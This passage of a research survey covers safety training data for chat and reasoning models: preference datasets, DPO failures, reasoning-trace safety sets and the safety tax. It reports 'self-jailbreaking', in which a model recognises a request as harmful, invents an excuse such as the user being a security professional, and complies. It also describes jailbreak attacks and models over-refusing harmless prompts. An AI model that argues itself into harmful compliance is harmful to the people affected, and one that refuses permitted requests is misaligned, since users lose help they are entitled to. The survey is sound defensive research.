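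HarmEval covers the same 53 kinds of harm as the training data, so AdvBench and MM-SafetyBench are better evidence of how the model handles new requests. Helpfulness scores rose with the amount of data. But SPA-VL's own helpfulness test consists mainly of instructions and requests for opinions, so it is a weak test of whether the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### BeaverTails-V and MM-RLHF

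BeaverTails-V, the training set for Safe RLHF-V, applies the two separate judgements to images. Ji, Chen and colleagues argue that the images in older sets add too little to the danger of a request. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B on prompts from SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, with and without the images. Adding the image raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 4.0% to 10.8% on SPA-VL and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V, so the harm in BeaverTails-V depends more on what the image contains.

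The researchers searched Yandex for images, using keywords that GPT-4 suggested and people refined, and filtered the results by hand. The images cover 20 kinds of harm. A vision-language model wrote eight prompts for each image, and several others answered about 32,000 of these prompts. For each prompt, the researchers picked one answer at random and paired it with the answer least similar to it in meaning. They also added some short refusals, because many of the models struggled to refuse concisely.

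The annotator was probably GPT-4o, since the paper justifies its labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators. It compared the answers separately for helpfulness and safety, and graded the harm in unsafe ones as minor, moderate or severe. On the safety scale, which runs from −3 to 3, a bare refusal scores 0, and a refusal that explains the danger and offers a better course can score up to 3. The scale therefore rewards the "hostage negotiation" that was largely missing from HH-RLHF.

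Safety was harder to learn from these pairs than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model identified the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while the cost model identified the safer one 54.5% of the time. With 30,000, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

Ji, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means no change. On the BeaverTails-V test, LLaVA-1.5 had a safety win rate of 23.5% after DPO on the helpfulness judgements and 79.3% after DPO on the safety judgements. Safe RLHF-V, which used both sets of judgements, was less safe than the model trained only for safety, but it improved on the original in both safety (57.9%) and helpfulness (77.0%).

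These win rates don't show how many answers were harmful. If GPT-4o also supplied the training labels, the win rates have the same circularity described earlier for SafeChain.

The method's results also depended heavily on the value chosen for a fixed $\lambda$, and some values produced gibberish. Letting $\lambda$ adapt during training worked better, but it needed a cap to keep the model from collapsing.

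The same experiments include MM-RLHF, another 2025 project on preference training for vision-language models, as a rival method. Training LLaVA-1.5 with this method on helpfulness judgements alone gave a safety win rate of 43.8% on SPA-VL's test. Training on safety judgements alone gave a rate of 70.3%, but a helpfulness win rate of only 36.9% on VLGuard, another image set. These figures measure MM-RLHF's training method, so they provide little evidence about the quality of its own preference pairs.

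### Preferred answers as training targets

A preferred answer is only judged better than one alternative, so it can still be unsafe. In the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, the preferred answer is the less harmful of two replies in a conversation that a worker was steering towards harm. In SPA-VL, 11.7% of preferred answers were rated unsafe, which amounts to about 10,900 training examples.

This problem could be even more common in BeaverTails, where 55% of the labels are "unsafe". If the safety of two answers to the same prompt were independent, both would be unsafe about 30% of the time ($0.55^2 \approx 0.30$), so the preferred answer would be unsafe too. The true share is probably higher, because some prompts draw unsafe answers much more often than others.

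This matters most for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which ignores the rejected answer. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests this may be why the model fine-tuned on older public safety data still had an attack success rate of 66.0% on direct HarmBench requests.

DPO doesn't remove the problem, because it still makes the less harmful answer more likely relative to the more harmful one when a model should give neither. SafeDPO, a variant that Cherednichenko and Klypa describe, uses the safety labels to discard pairs in which both answers are unsafe and to swap the two answers when only the preferred one is unsafe.

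### When preference training fails

Repairing the labels does not by itself prevent over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned pretrained models from eight families on general instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods. DPO and SafeDPO lowered ASR the most, but they also raised over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench and made ordinary answers worse. IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers rather than one that keeps growing, avoided most of these side effects but improved safety only slightly.

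They also tracked how likely the preferred answers were while training a Gemma 2 model. These answers became much less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO, as in outcome B. The researchers' own method, Suan, adds a penalty when either answer's probability moves far from its starting point. Suan came close to DPO on safety, with less over-refusal and better answers. However, the researchers tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which may have favored Suan.

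The source of the answers can also matter. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on general and safety data, then applied DPO with pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, varying only the source of the pairs. The table gives ASR on 100 AdvBench prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Only answers with the worst of five harm ratings count as failures.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
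|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o's answer preferred, model's own rejected | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |

Pairs made from the model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for all six models, and the overall result was the same with prompts from HH-RLHF. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own did far worse, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests barely differed between sources, so they would not have revealed this difference in safety.

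Wang, Chen and colleagues think the models learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly. A model can lower its loss on such pairs by sounding more like GPT-4o, without learning anything about harm. But they couldn't identify which cue the models used. With a similar set that paired human-chosen answers with the model's own, ASR was 51%, compared with 49% after they matched the answers' average length, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched relevance.

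The GPT-4o pairs were also labeled less carefully, because GPT-4o's answer was automatically marked as preferred, whether or not it was safer. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two sources ranked by a reward model. In that comparison, using the model's own answers lowered ASR for all six models, by 2 to 15 percentage points. With 100 prompts each, the smallest differences could easily be chance.

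The same problem could explain why Olmo 3's unsafe rate rose slightly during DPO, since its preference pairs also compare a large model's answers with a much smaller model's.

SPA-VL seems to suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on about 10,000 pairs from different groups of models and tested it on AdvBench prompts with an added instruction to begin the answer by agreeing. ASR was 6.5% with pairs from all 12 models, 65.4% with pairs from only the three safest, and 60.8% with pairs from only the five least safe. But they did not test pairs made entirely from LLaVA's own answers, so the two studies don't contradict each other. SPA-VL also took both preferred and rejected answers from a variety of models, which makes any one model's style a less reliable guide to the label.

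Using a model's own answers doesn't guarantee success either. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times on their small Brazilian-Portuguese models before turning to SFT for safety:

1. For the first attempt, they took pairs from the harmful part of an existing Portuguese dataset. The model over-optimised on them and became no safer.
2. In the second, the model generated the pairs itself, with a refusal preferred over a harmful answer it had given. Training accuracy reached almost 100%, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.
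3. The third used about 28,400 pairs from other developers, on the newer model. It didn't make the model safer.

The second attempt resembles outcome C. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reported training scores imply that the log-probability of the preferred refusals rose by about 8.5, making them roughly 5,000 times as likely. But in a 50-token refusal, each token became only about 19% more likely on average. A model that strongly tends to comply can still start its answer with "Sure", and this doesn't show up in DPO's training scores because they compare two finished answers.

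Too little data may have contributed to that failure, since LLaVA also changed little on AdvBench until it was trained on more than 1,000 pairs. A lack of data can't explain the third attempt. SFT with refusals as direct targets worked on the newer model, raising its safety rate from about 1–3% to the 97.2% reported earlier. Menezes and colleagues advise developers to check what the model writes on its own before trusting DPO's training scores.

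## What safety data has been built for reasoning models?

A harmful prompt paired with a bare refusal gives a reasoning model no example of how to reason about the request before answering. Training a chat model to reason can also weaken refusals it learned earlier.

DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning the Llama 3.3 chat model on long reasoning traces. Jiang and colleagues compared the safety of the two models by giving GPT-4o 350 pairs of answers to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak prompts and asking which answer was safer. GPT-4o chose the Llama 3.3 answer in 45.7% of pairs and the R1-70B answer in 32.3%. R1-70B did better than the pretrained Llama 3.1 in a similar comparison, so some of Llama 3.3's safety tuning probably remained after the fine-tuning.

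R1-70B started as a safety-tuned chat model, so it can help show whether learning to reason weakens safety. DeepSeek built the R1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from pretrained models without safety tuning. Their low scores compared with chat models of the same size therefore reflect missing safety training, not a loss caused by learning to reason.

### Reasoning towards a harmful answer

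In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on StrongREJECT. Attack success rates (ASRs) were below 5% before the models were trained to reason and 60–95% afterward. This training covered harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. For the s1.1 models, which started as Qwen chat models, 1,000 examples were enough to cause the change.

Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 2 out of 5, a score that an otherwise unhelpful answer can get for one useful detail. They also fixed the traces at 500 tokens. These choices make the rates hard to compare with those from other studies, but the difference between the two groups of models is far too large for strict scoring alone to explain.

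Many of the harmful answers followed a pattern that Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model recognises that a request is harmful, then invents a reason to fulfil it. For example, when asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model noted that this was a serious crime. It then speculated that the user might be a security professional, although the prompt didn't mention security work, and wrote the plan.

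These models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked three of them to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the models labelled 95–99% as unsafe. Common phrases in the models' excuses, such as "maybe the user", did not appear in the s1.1 training data, so the models had not simply copied them. However, self-jailbreaking accounted for only about 20–60% of successful attacks, so other failures matter too.

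To test whether the excuses caused the harmful answers, the researchers measured two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to perceived harm. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance score rose by 3.1 and the harm score fell by 2.9. When the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, neither score changed much. When they strengthened the perceived-harm pattern after an excuse, the model started refusing again.

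An experiment by Jiang and colleagues fits this explanation. They forced R1-7B to skip its reasoning by starting each response with an empty trace. Its share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on StrongREJECT and from 49.6% to 89.2% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. But this gives up the reasoning that makes the model useful. Training the same model on GPT-3.5's answers, which have no traces, also made it much safer but cut its score on a coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%. Safety data for reasoning models is meant to avoid this loss of ability, called the safety tax.

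### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about written safety rules. OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It then fine-tuned the model on the kind of example described earlier, in which a model writes a trace with the policy in its prompt and the developers remove the policy afterwards. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with part of the reward coming from a judge that can read the policy.

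Older methods also use written rules, but only to decide which answers are better, so the model has to infer the rules from many labelled examples. In deliberative alignment, the training text includes the rule and the reasoning that applies it. The fine-tuning loss therefore covers every token of that reasoning as well as the refusal.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded question about how to take payments for a pornography site that the police can't trace, and tells the model to answer without showing the decoded question. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, and checks the request against the policy on helping people break the law. It then refuses in one sentence.

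OpenAI reports that o1 resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about policies. OpenAI kept its data and training pipeline private, so researchers elsewhere had to build their own.

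### Four open training sets

SafeChain was an early open safety dataset with long reasoning traces. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 12,500 from each of its four categories, and had R1-70B answer each prompt five times. The Llama Guard filter described earlier kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, which left 40,000 examples. Since half of the original prompts were benign, SafeChain trains models to give helpful answers as well as refusals. But the filter also removed the prompts on which R1-70B most needed correction.

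STAR-1 follows deliberative alignment more closely and is far smaller. Wang and colleagues began with the 40,961 harmful prompts left after they removed duplicates from their pool of 529,816. They then narrowed these down in four steps:

1. GPT-4o sorted the prompts into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and criminal behavior.
2. The researchers wrote a policy for each category, based on rules published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 received each prompt with the matching policy and wrote a trace and an answer.
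3. GPT-4o scored each result on three criteria: whether the trace and answer were safe, whether the trace applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples, about 6%, got 10 out of 10 on all three.
4. A balancing rule reduced these to 1,000.

The balancing rule gives every example $x$ a discard score:

$$d(x)=p_s(x)\times p_c(x)$$

Here $p_s(x)$ is the share of the current set that comes from the same source as $x$, and $p_c(x)$ is the share in the same category. If either share is below average, the score is 0 instead. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score until 1,000 remained. This rule does not remove examples at random, although they call the score a probability.

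If 2,000 examples remain, with 400 from one source and 500 in one category, an example in both groups scores $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. An example from a source with a below-average share scores 0, even if its category is large. The rule therefore trims examples that are common in both respects and spares rare ones.

In a typical STAR-1 example, a user asks where to hire a hacker to break into Walmart's customer database. In the reasoning trace, the model identifies the policy on criminal behavior, cites the section that forbids help with crimes such as hacking, and decides to refuse.

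*RealSafe-R1* (2025) also uses DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, but without a separate policy for each category. The researchers instructed R1 to look for legal and ethical risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly if the risks were obvious. They kept 15,000 responses with explicit refusals. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates R1's safety as moderate, about level with the GPT-4o of May 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, which use R1 as a teacher, therefore rely on special instructions and filters to get better reasoning from it than it would normally produce.

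In *UnsafeChain*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) take the opposite approach to SafeChain's filter. They argue that models should learn from "hard prompts", which tend to draw unsafe answers. R1-8B answers each prompt, and Llama Guard checks the answer. If it is unsafe, GPT-4.1 rewrites it as a safe answer with step-by-step reasoning, and Llama Guard checks the new version.

The full set has 13,604 examples, of which 10,000 come from WildJailbreak. Another 2,391 cover school mathematics, coding and factual questions. The set also includes prompts that aren't hard, since only 126 of its 213 StrongREJECT prompts had drawn unsafe answers.

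| Set | Examples | Prompts | Who wrote the traces | Written policy for each category | How the researchers chose examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 40,000 | WildJailbreak, harmful and benign | R1-70B | No | All five responses safe |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | Harmful prompts from 18 sources | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Full marks on three criteria, then balancing |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | PKU-SafeRLHF, JailbreakV-28k | DeepSeek-R1 | No | Explicit refusals |
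| UnsafeChain | 13,604 | WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT, HH-RLHF, general questions | GPT-4.1 | No | Corrections of unsafe answers, plus other examples |

### What training on STAR-1 achieved

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five R1 models on STAR-1, going through the data five times. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. The table gives the average share of safe responses on StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and harmful prompts from WildChat.

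| Model size | R1 model | After STAR-1 | Ordinary chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 81.6% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 80.7% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 86.5% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 88.0% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied between tests. The 8B model scored 100% on StrongREJECT and 99% on JailbreakBench, but 92.8% on WildJailbreak and 86.8% on WildChat, whose prompts came from real users. It gave unsafe responses to about one in eight WildChat prompts. Some of STAR-1's sources are also benchmarks that share prompts with JailbreakBench, so some of the requests in that test may not have been new to the model.

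STAR-1 also did much better than SafeChain in the same tests. The 7B model gave safe responses 70.6% of the time after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples and 67.1% after training on a random 1,000, so the extra examples added little. Wang and colleagues credit STAR-1's lead mainly to its policy-based reasoning and strict filtering.

The 7B model had a safety rate of 93.3% after training on the top-scoring STAR-1 examples, compared with 83.9% after training on 1,000 lower-scoring candidates, which suggests that the filter helps. The effect of the policies is less clear because STAR-1 and SafeChain also differ in their prompts and teachers. STAR-1 has only harmful prompts, while SafeChain includes many benign prompts with helpful answers. A model trained only on harmful prompts can score well on these four tests by refusing too often.

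Two models trained on STAR-1 did over-refuse, answering only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless prompts on average. To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless versions of the training prompts and DeepSeek-R1 answer them. Adding 915 of these examples raised the figure to 78.1% but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The researchers also removed the traces from STAR-1 and trained on the answers alone.

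| Model | Type | STAR-1 with traces | STAR-1 without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Reasoning | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Reasoning | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Chat | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Chat | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama 8B | Chat | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Traces made the reasoning models safer, especially the smallest one, but made the chat models slightly less safe. So a dataset in the wrong format can do worse even when its prompts and final answers are the same. With only three models of each type, it isn't clear whether the benefit of traces shrinks as models get larger.

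### Why safe traces can teach unsafe habits

The simplest way to build a safety dataset for reasoning models is to collect R1's traces and keep the safe ones. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found that training on this data worked poorly against jailbreaks. They combined 200 HarmBench requests with 20 jailbreak templates, had R1 respond, and used the ReasoningShield classifier to remove unsafe traces and answers. They then trained four models on 1,000 of the remaining examples and 100 harmless XSTest prompts with helpful answers.

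The evaluation used 50 AdvBench requests in three forms: the plain request, a persuasive version, and a version produced by PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the request. Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, helped most when the request was undisguised. For R1-7B, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 20% on plain requests, but only from 66% to 54% against PAIR.

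Zhang and colleagues read the training traces and identified five risky patterns. For the Jane Smith prompt described earlier, they might look like this:

- **Lack of safety awareness:** The model treats the therapy notes as a writing exercise and never considers the harm.
- **Strong vacillation:** It recognises the harm but debates whether to write the notes anyway because the user claims she consented.
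- **Weak vacillation:** It decides not to write the notes but considers playing along with the invented research project.
- **Harmful additions:** It refuses but mentions details that would help someone obtain the notes.
- **Inconsistency:** It concludes that it should refuse, then writes the notes.

ReasoningShield removed many of the traces with other patterns, but the share with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. This is understandable because these traces contain nothing directly harmful. They can still teach a model to take a jailbreak's story seriously, and the model may then go further with a different prompt.

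An experiment with 250 examples in each training set supports this explanation. Removing traces with any of the other four patterns did not lower R1-7B's ASR. Also removing traces with weak vacillation cut it from 45% to 21%. However, only 6.6% of R1's original responses had none of the five patterns, so filtering this strictly discards most of the data.

The researchers therefore changed the instructions they gave R1. They first used the RealSafe-R1 prompt, which contains an instruction to look for risks. They then wrote their own prompt, which added instructions to refuse harmful requests immediately, ignore fictional framing, and begin the final answer with "Sorry". The average ASR against PAIR across the four models was 63% with plain R1 traces and 13% with traces from the new prompt.

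### How much reasoning is needed?

Zhang and colleagues also tried much simpler traces. GPT-4o wrote short traces that explained the danger and template traces that checked a request against eight categories of harm, such as violence and privacy. A final version had an empty trace followed by the same one-sentence refusal every time. The table gives the average ASR over the three forms of request and the range of over-refusal rates on XSTest.

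| Training traces | R1-7B | R1-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-32B | Over-refusal, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.8–2.7% |
| R1, plain prompt | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% | 0.7–2.7% |
| R1, RealSafe-R1 prompt | 14.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 4.7–6.7% |
| R1, new prompt | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 5.3–10.7% |
| GPT-4o, short | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 2.7–12.0% |
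| GPT-4o, template | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 6.0–14.7% |
| Empty trace | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% | 2.0–10.0% |

Short and template traces were about as effective as the longer ones from R1. The short traces averaged about 155 tokens, compared with 397 for those generated with the new R1 prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recognising a harmful request takes less reasoning than solving a maths problem. The extra text in long traces often considers innocent explanations for the request, which rarely changes the decision.

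The comparison mixes the effect of trace length with that of the teacher model, because GPT-4o wrote the short traces and R1 wrote the long ones. The teacher made a difference, since R1-7B's average ASR was 7.3% with short traces from GPT-4o but 14.7% with short traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both rates are well below the 38.0% for plain R1 traces. With only 50 test requests, small differences in the table could also be due to chance.

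The effect of empty traces varied by model. They did not help R1-7B. They lowered Qwen3-14B's average ASR to 1.3%, tied for the lowest in the table, but cut its coding score from 63.9% to 25.9%. Removing the traces from STAR-1 harmed safety less, perhaps because its answers still varied with the request. Zhang and colleagues' version used the same refusal for every harmful prompt.

The 100 harmless examples were needed to limit over-refusal. Without them, R1-7B's average ASR fell to 1.3–2.0% for the three better kinds of trace, but its over-refusal rate reached as high as 54.7%. The rates in the table probably overstate the benefit of these examples, since they came from XSTest and the remaining 150 XSTest prompts served as the over-refusal test.

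### Comparing the sets

The ranking of the four open sets depends on the test and the training method. Zhang and colleagues compared the published 7B models trained on STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 data. Both refused all 50 plain AdvBench requests. PAIR attacks succeeded 42% of the time against the STAR-1 model and 8% of the time against the RealSafe-R1 model. The RealSafe-R1 data had far more examples and included jailbreak prompts. The STAR-1 model refused 34% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and the RealSafe-R1 model refused 36%.

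*RealSafe-R1* reports a similar lead over SafeChain. On StrongREJECT, which scores harm from 0 to 1, the 8B RealSafe-R1 model averaged 0.00 and the 8B SafeChain model averaged 0.19. But RealSafe-R1 also refused more safe prompts than the original R1 models, so part of its advantage may come from a general tendency to refuse.

Tomar and colleagues compared UnsafeChain with SafeChain and STAR-1. They trained all the models in the same lighter way, updating only small add-on modules and going through the data twice. Under these conditions, STAR-1 made much less difference to R1-8B than in the original study.

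| Safe responses from R1-8B | Original study: before → after STAR-1 | Tomar and colleagues: before → after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 59.1% → 100.0% | 31.6% → 48.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 42.0% → 99.0% | 53.0% → 57.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 53.2% → 92.8% | 64.8% → 67.6% |

Using identical settings can put a small dataset at a disadvantage, because two passes through 1,000 examples give the model far fewer training steps than two passes through 13,604. These results therefore show that STAR-1 needs heavier training, but they provide little evidence about which dataset would be best with settings chosen for each.

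The full UnsafeChain set did best on WildJailbreak, where R1-8B gave safe responses 77.2% of the time, but most of UnsafeChain's training prompts also come from WildJailbreak. On JailbreakBench, which UnsafeChain did not draw from, the rate was 59.7%, only two points above STAR-1's.

Tomar and colleagues also selected 1,000 of UnsafeChain's hardest examples and compared them with STAR-1 on 36 measures of safety and general ability. The UnsafeChain subset did better on 21, worse on 14 and the same on one. If the measures were independent and the two sets equally good, the UnsafeChain subset would still do better on at least 21 of the 35 untied measures about 15% of the time. This is weak evidence that hard prompts make better training data.

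Yong and Bach tested a much smaller amount of STAR-1, adding 50 of its examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples for s1.1 and retraining the 7B model from its original chat version. ASR fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, it fell from 90.7% to 19.7%, still about four times the StrongREJECT rate. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still made excuses for complying but refused anyway.

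A similar experiment with a Llama 8B model reduced ASR to 8.1% on StrongREJECT and 24.6% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach list rates of 7.8% and 21.4% for the full STAR-1 dataset, which suggests that more examples of the same kind would add little. They conclude that safety reasoning data should include adversarial prompts.

Adversarial prompts alone don't seem to be enough, though. SafeChain takes many of its prompts from WildJailbreak's adversarial examples, but its ASR on WildJailbreak was still 47.0% in the same comparison. Its filter may be part of the reason, since it kept only prompts that R1-70B already handled safely all five times.

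## Does it matter who writes the training answers?

The open safety sets for reasoning models differ in their prompts, their teachers and the style of their answers, so ranking them can't show which of these explains the results. Some experiments narrow this down by keeping the prompts the same and changing only the answers or the way a model learns from them. They measure reasoning as well as safety, because a change that makes a model safer can also make it worse at mathematics or coding.

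### The safety tax

The safety tax is the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety tuning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in performance from the model before tuning, with parameters $\theta_0$, to the model afterwards, with parameters $\theta$:

$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

Here $J_r$ is a reasoning score, such as average accuracy on a set of tests. A model that falls from 70% to 66% has a tax of 4 points, and one that improves has a tax of zero. The idea is older than reasoning models. In their survey, Wang and colleagues link it to the "alignment tax", the loss of skills such as translation and reading comprehension after training on human preferences.

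The name comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), which tested safety tuning on models already trained to reason. It compared SafeChain with DirectRefusal, a dataset that puts the same short trace before every refusal. Safety tuning made the models safer but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. DirectRefusal improved safety more than SafeChain, but also reduced reasoning accuracy more.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained seven models separately on DirectRefusal and SafeChain. The R1-8B results show the same pattern. DirectRefusal cut the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, from 52.0% to 21.9%, while average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 67.7% to 62.9%. With SafeChain, ASR fell only to 44.4%, and accuracy fell to 64.1%. DirectRefusal also made the model refuse half of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared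 with 1.6% for SafeChain. Over all seven models, however, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with each set, so DirectRefusal doesn't always reduce accuracy more than SafeChain does.

Safety training doesn't always lower scores either. Qwen3-8B scored 76.1% before safety tuning and 78–79% after training on either set. Part of that gain may come from how the tests were scored. Lee and colleagues measured the original Qwen3-8B at 85.3% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, while *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5%. If the lower figure reflects answers whose format the scoring program misread, any further training could have raised it.

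### Why another model's answers may cost reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in the training answer. If another model wrote the answer, many of those tokens reflect differences from the model being trained that are unrelated to safety, such as phrasing or the order of steps. Learning these differences may disturb how the model reasons about everything else.

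Lee and colleagues describe this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two are identical. For a single prompt, let $p$ be the model's own distribution over answers, $\alpha$ the probability that its answer passes a safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of its answers that pass. For any source of safe answers $r$,

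$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)} = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

Removing unsafe answers makes the first term unavoidable. Using somebody else's safe answers adds the second term, which is zero only when $r = p^+$.

Suppose a model answers the Jane Smith prompt with invented therapy notes 60% of the time, refusal A 30% of the time and refusal B 10% of the time. Filtering out the invented notes leaves 75% A and 25% B, at a distance of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$ from the original model. A teacher that gives A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time is just as safe, but its distance is 1.47, and the extra 0.55 comes purely from a difference in style.

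Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee better reasoning, so they also tested the explanation by swapping data. They had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B generate safety data under the same instructions, then trained each model on the other's answers. Both became worse at reasoning, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points. R1-1.5B's weaker reasoning could account for part of that loss, but not for its own decline after training on the stronger model's answers. Larger models from the same two families gave similar results.

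Two further findings fit the explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models lost more reasoning ability when the safety data differed more from their own distribution. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 7.35 on STAR-1's answers and 1.55 on the model's own safety answers. This perplexity gap is weaker evidence than the swap, because formulaic refusals are easy to predict whoever writes them.

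### Letting the model write its own answers

ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, assumes that a model which complies with harmful requests often still knows how to refuse them. It has four steps:

1. Take SafeChain's harmful prompts and put an instruction in front of each one, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse.
2. Have the model write a trace and an answer to each. It answers the harmless prompts without any added instruction.
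3. Remove every response that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, with the instruction removed from the prompts.

The last step resembles deliberative alignment, except that a one-line instruction replaces the written policy. The filter removed 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 12.9% of R1-1.5B's.

SafeChain and ThinkSafe start from the same prompts, so the table mostly compares their training answers. ASR is averaged over the three benchmarks named above, and accuracy over the four reasoning tests.

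| Model | ASR before | ASR, SafeChain | ASR, ThinkSafe | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SafeChain | Accuracy, ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 44.9% | 39.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 49.6% | 22.5% | 64.9% | 60.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 41.5% | 5.8% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 38.9% | 5.6% | 76.1% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-1.5B | 67.0% | 61.0% | 55.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 57.3% |
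| R1-7B | 57.9% | 50.5% | 39.2% | 69.2% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| R1-8B | 52.0% | 44.4% | 24.9% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe had a lower ASR than SafeChain for every model and lowered accuracy by about a point at most. Training on SafeChain made three of the Qwen3 models less safe. STAR-1, which has different prompts, beat ThinkSafe on safety for R1-8B, with an ASR of 14.1%, but accuracy fell to 64.5% and refusals on XSTest rose to 12.0%.

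The instruction to refuse was essential. Lee and colleagues also had models answer without it and applied SafeChain's filter, which requires all five responses to a prompt to be safe. A prompt that a model answers safely half the time passes with a probability of $0.5^5$, about 3%. Their "safety average" combines the three harmful-answer rates with the refusal rate on XSTest, and lower is better. For Qwen3-8B, it was 19.6% before training, 21.3% after training on the answers generated without the instruction, and 4.5% after ThinkSafe.

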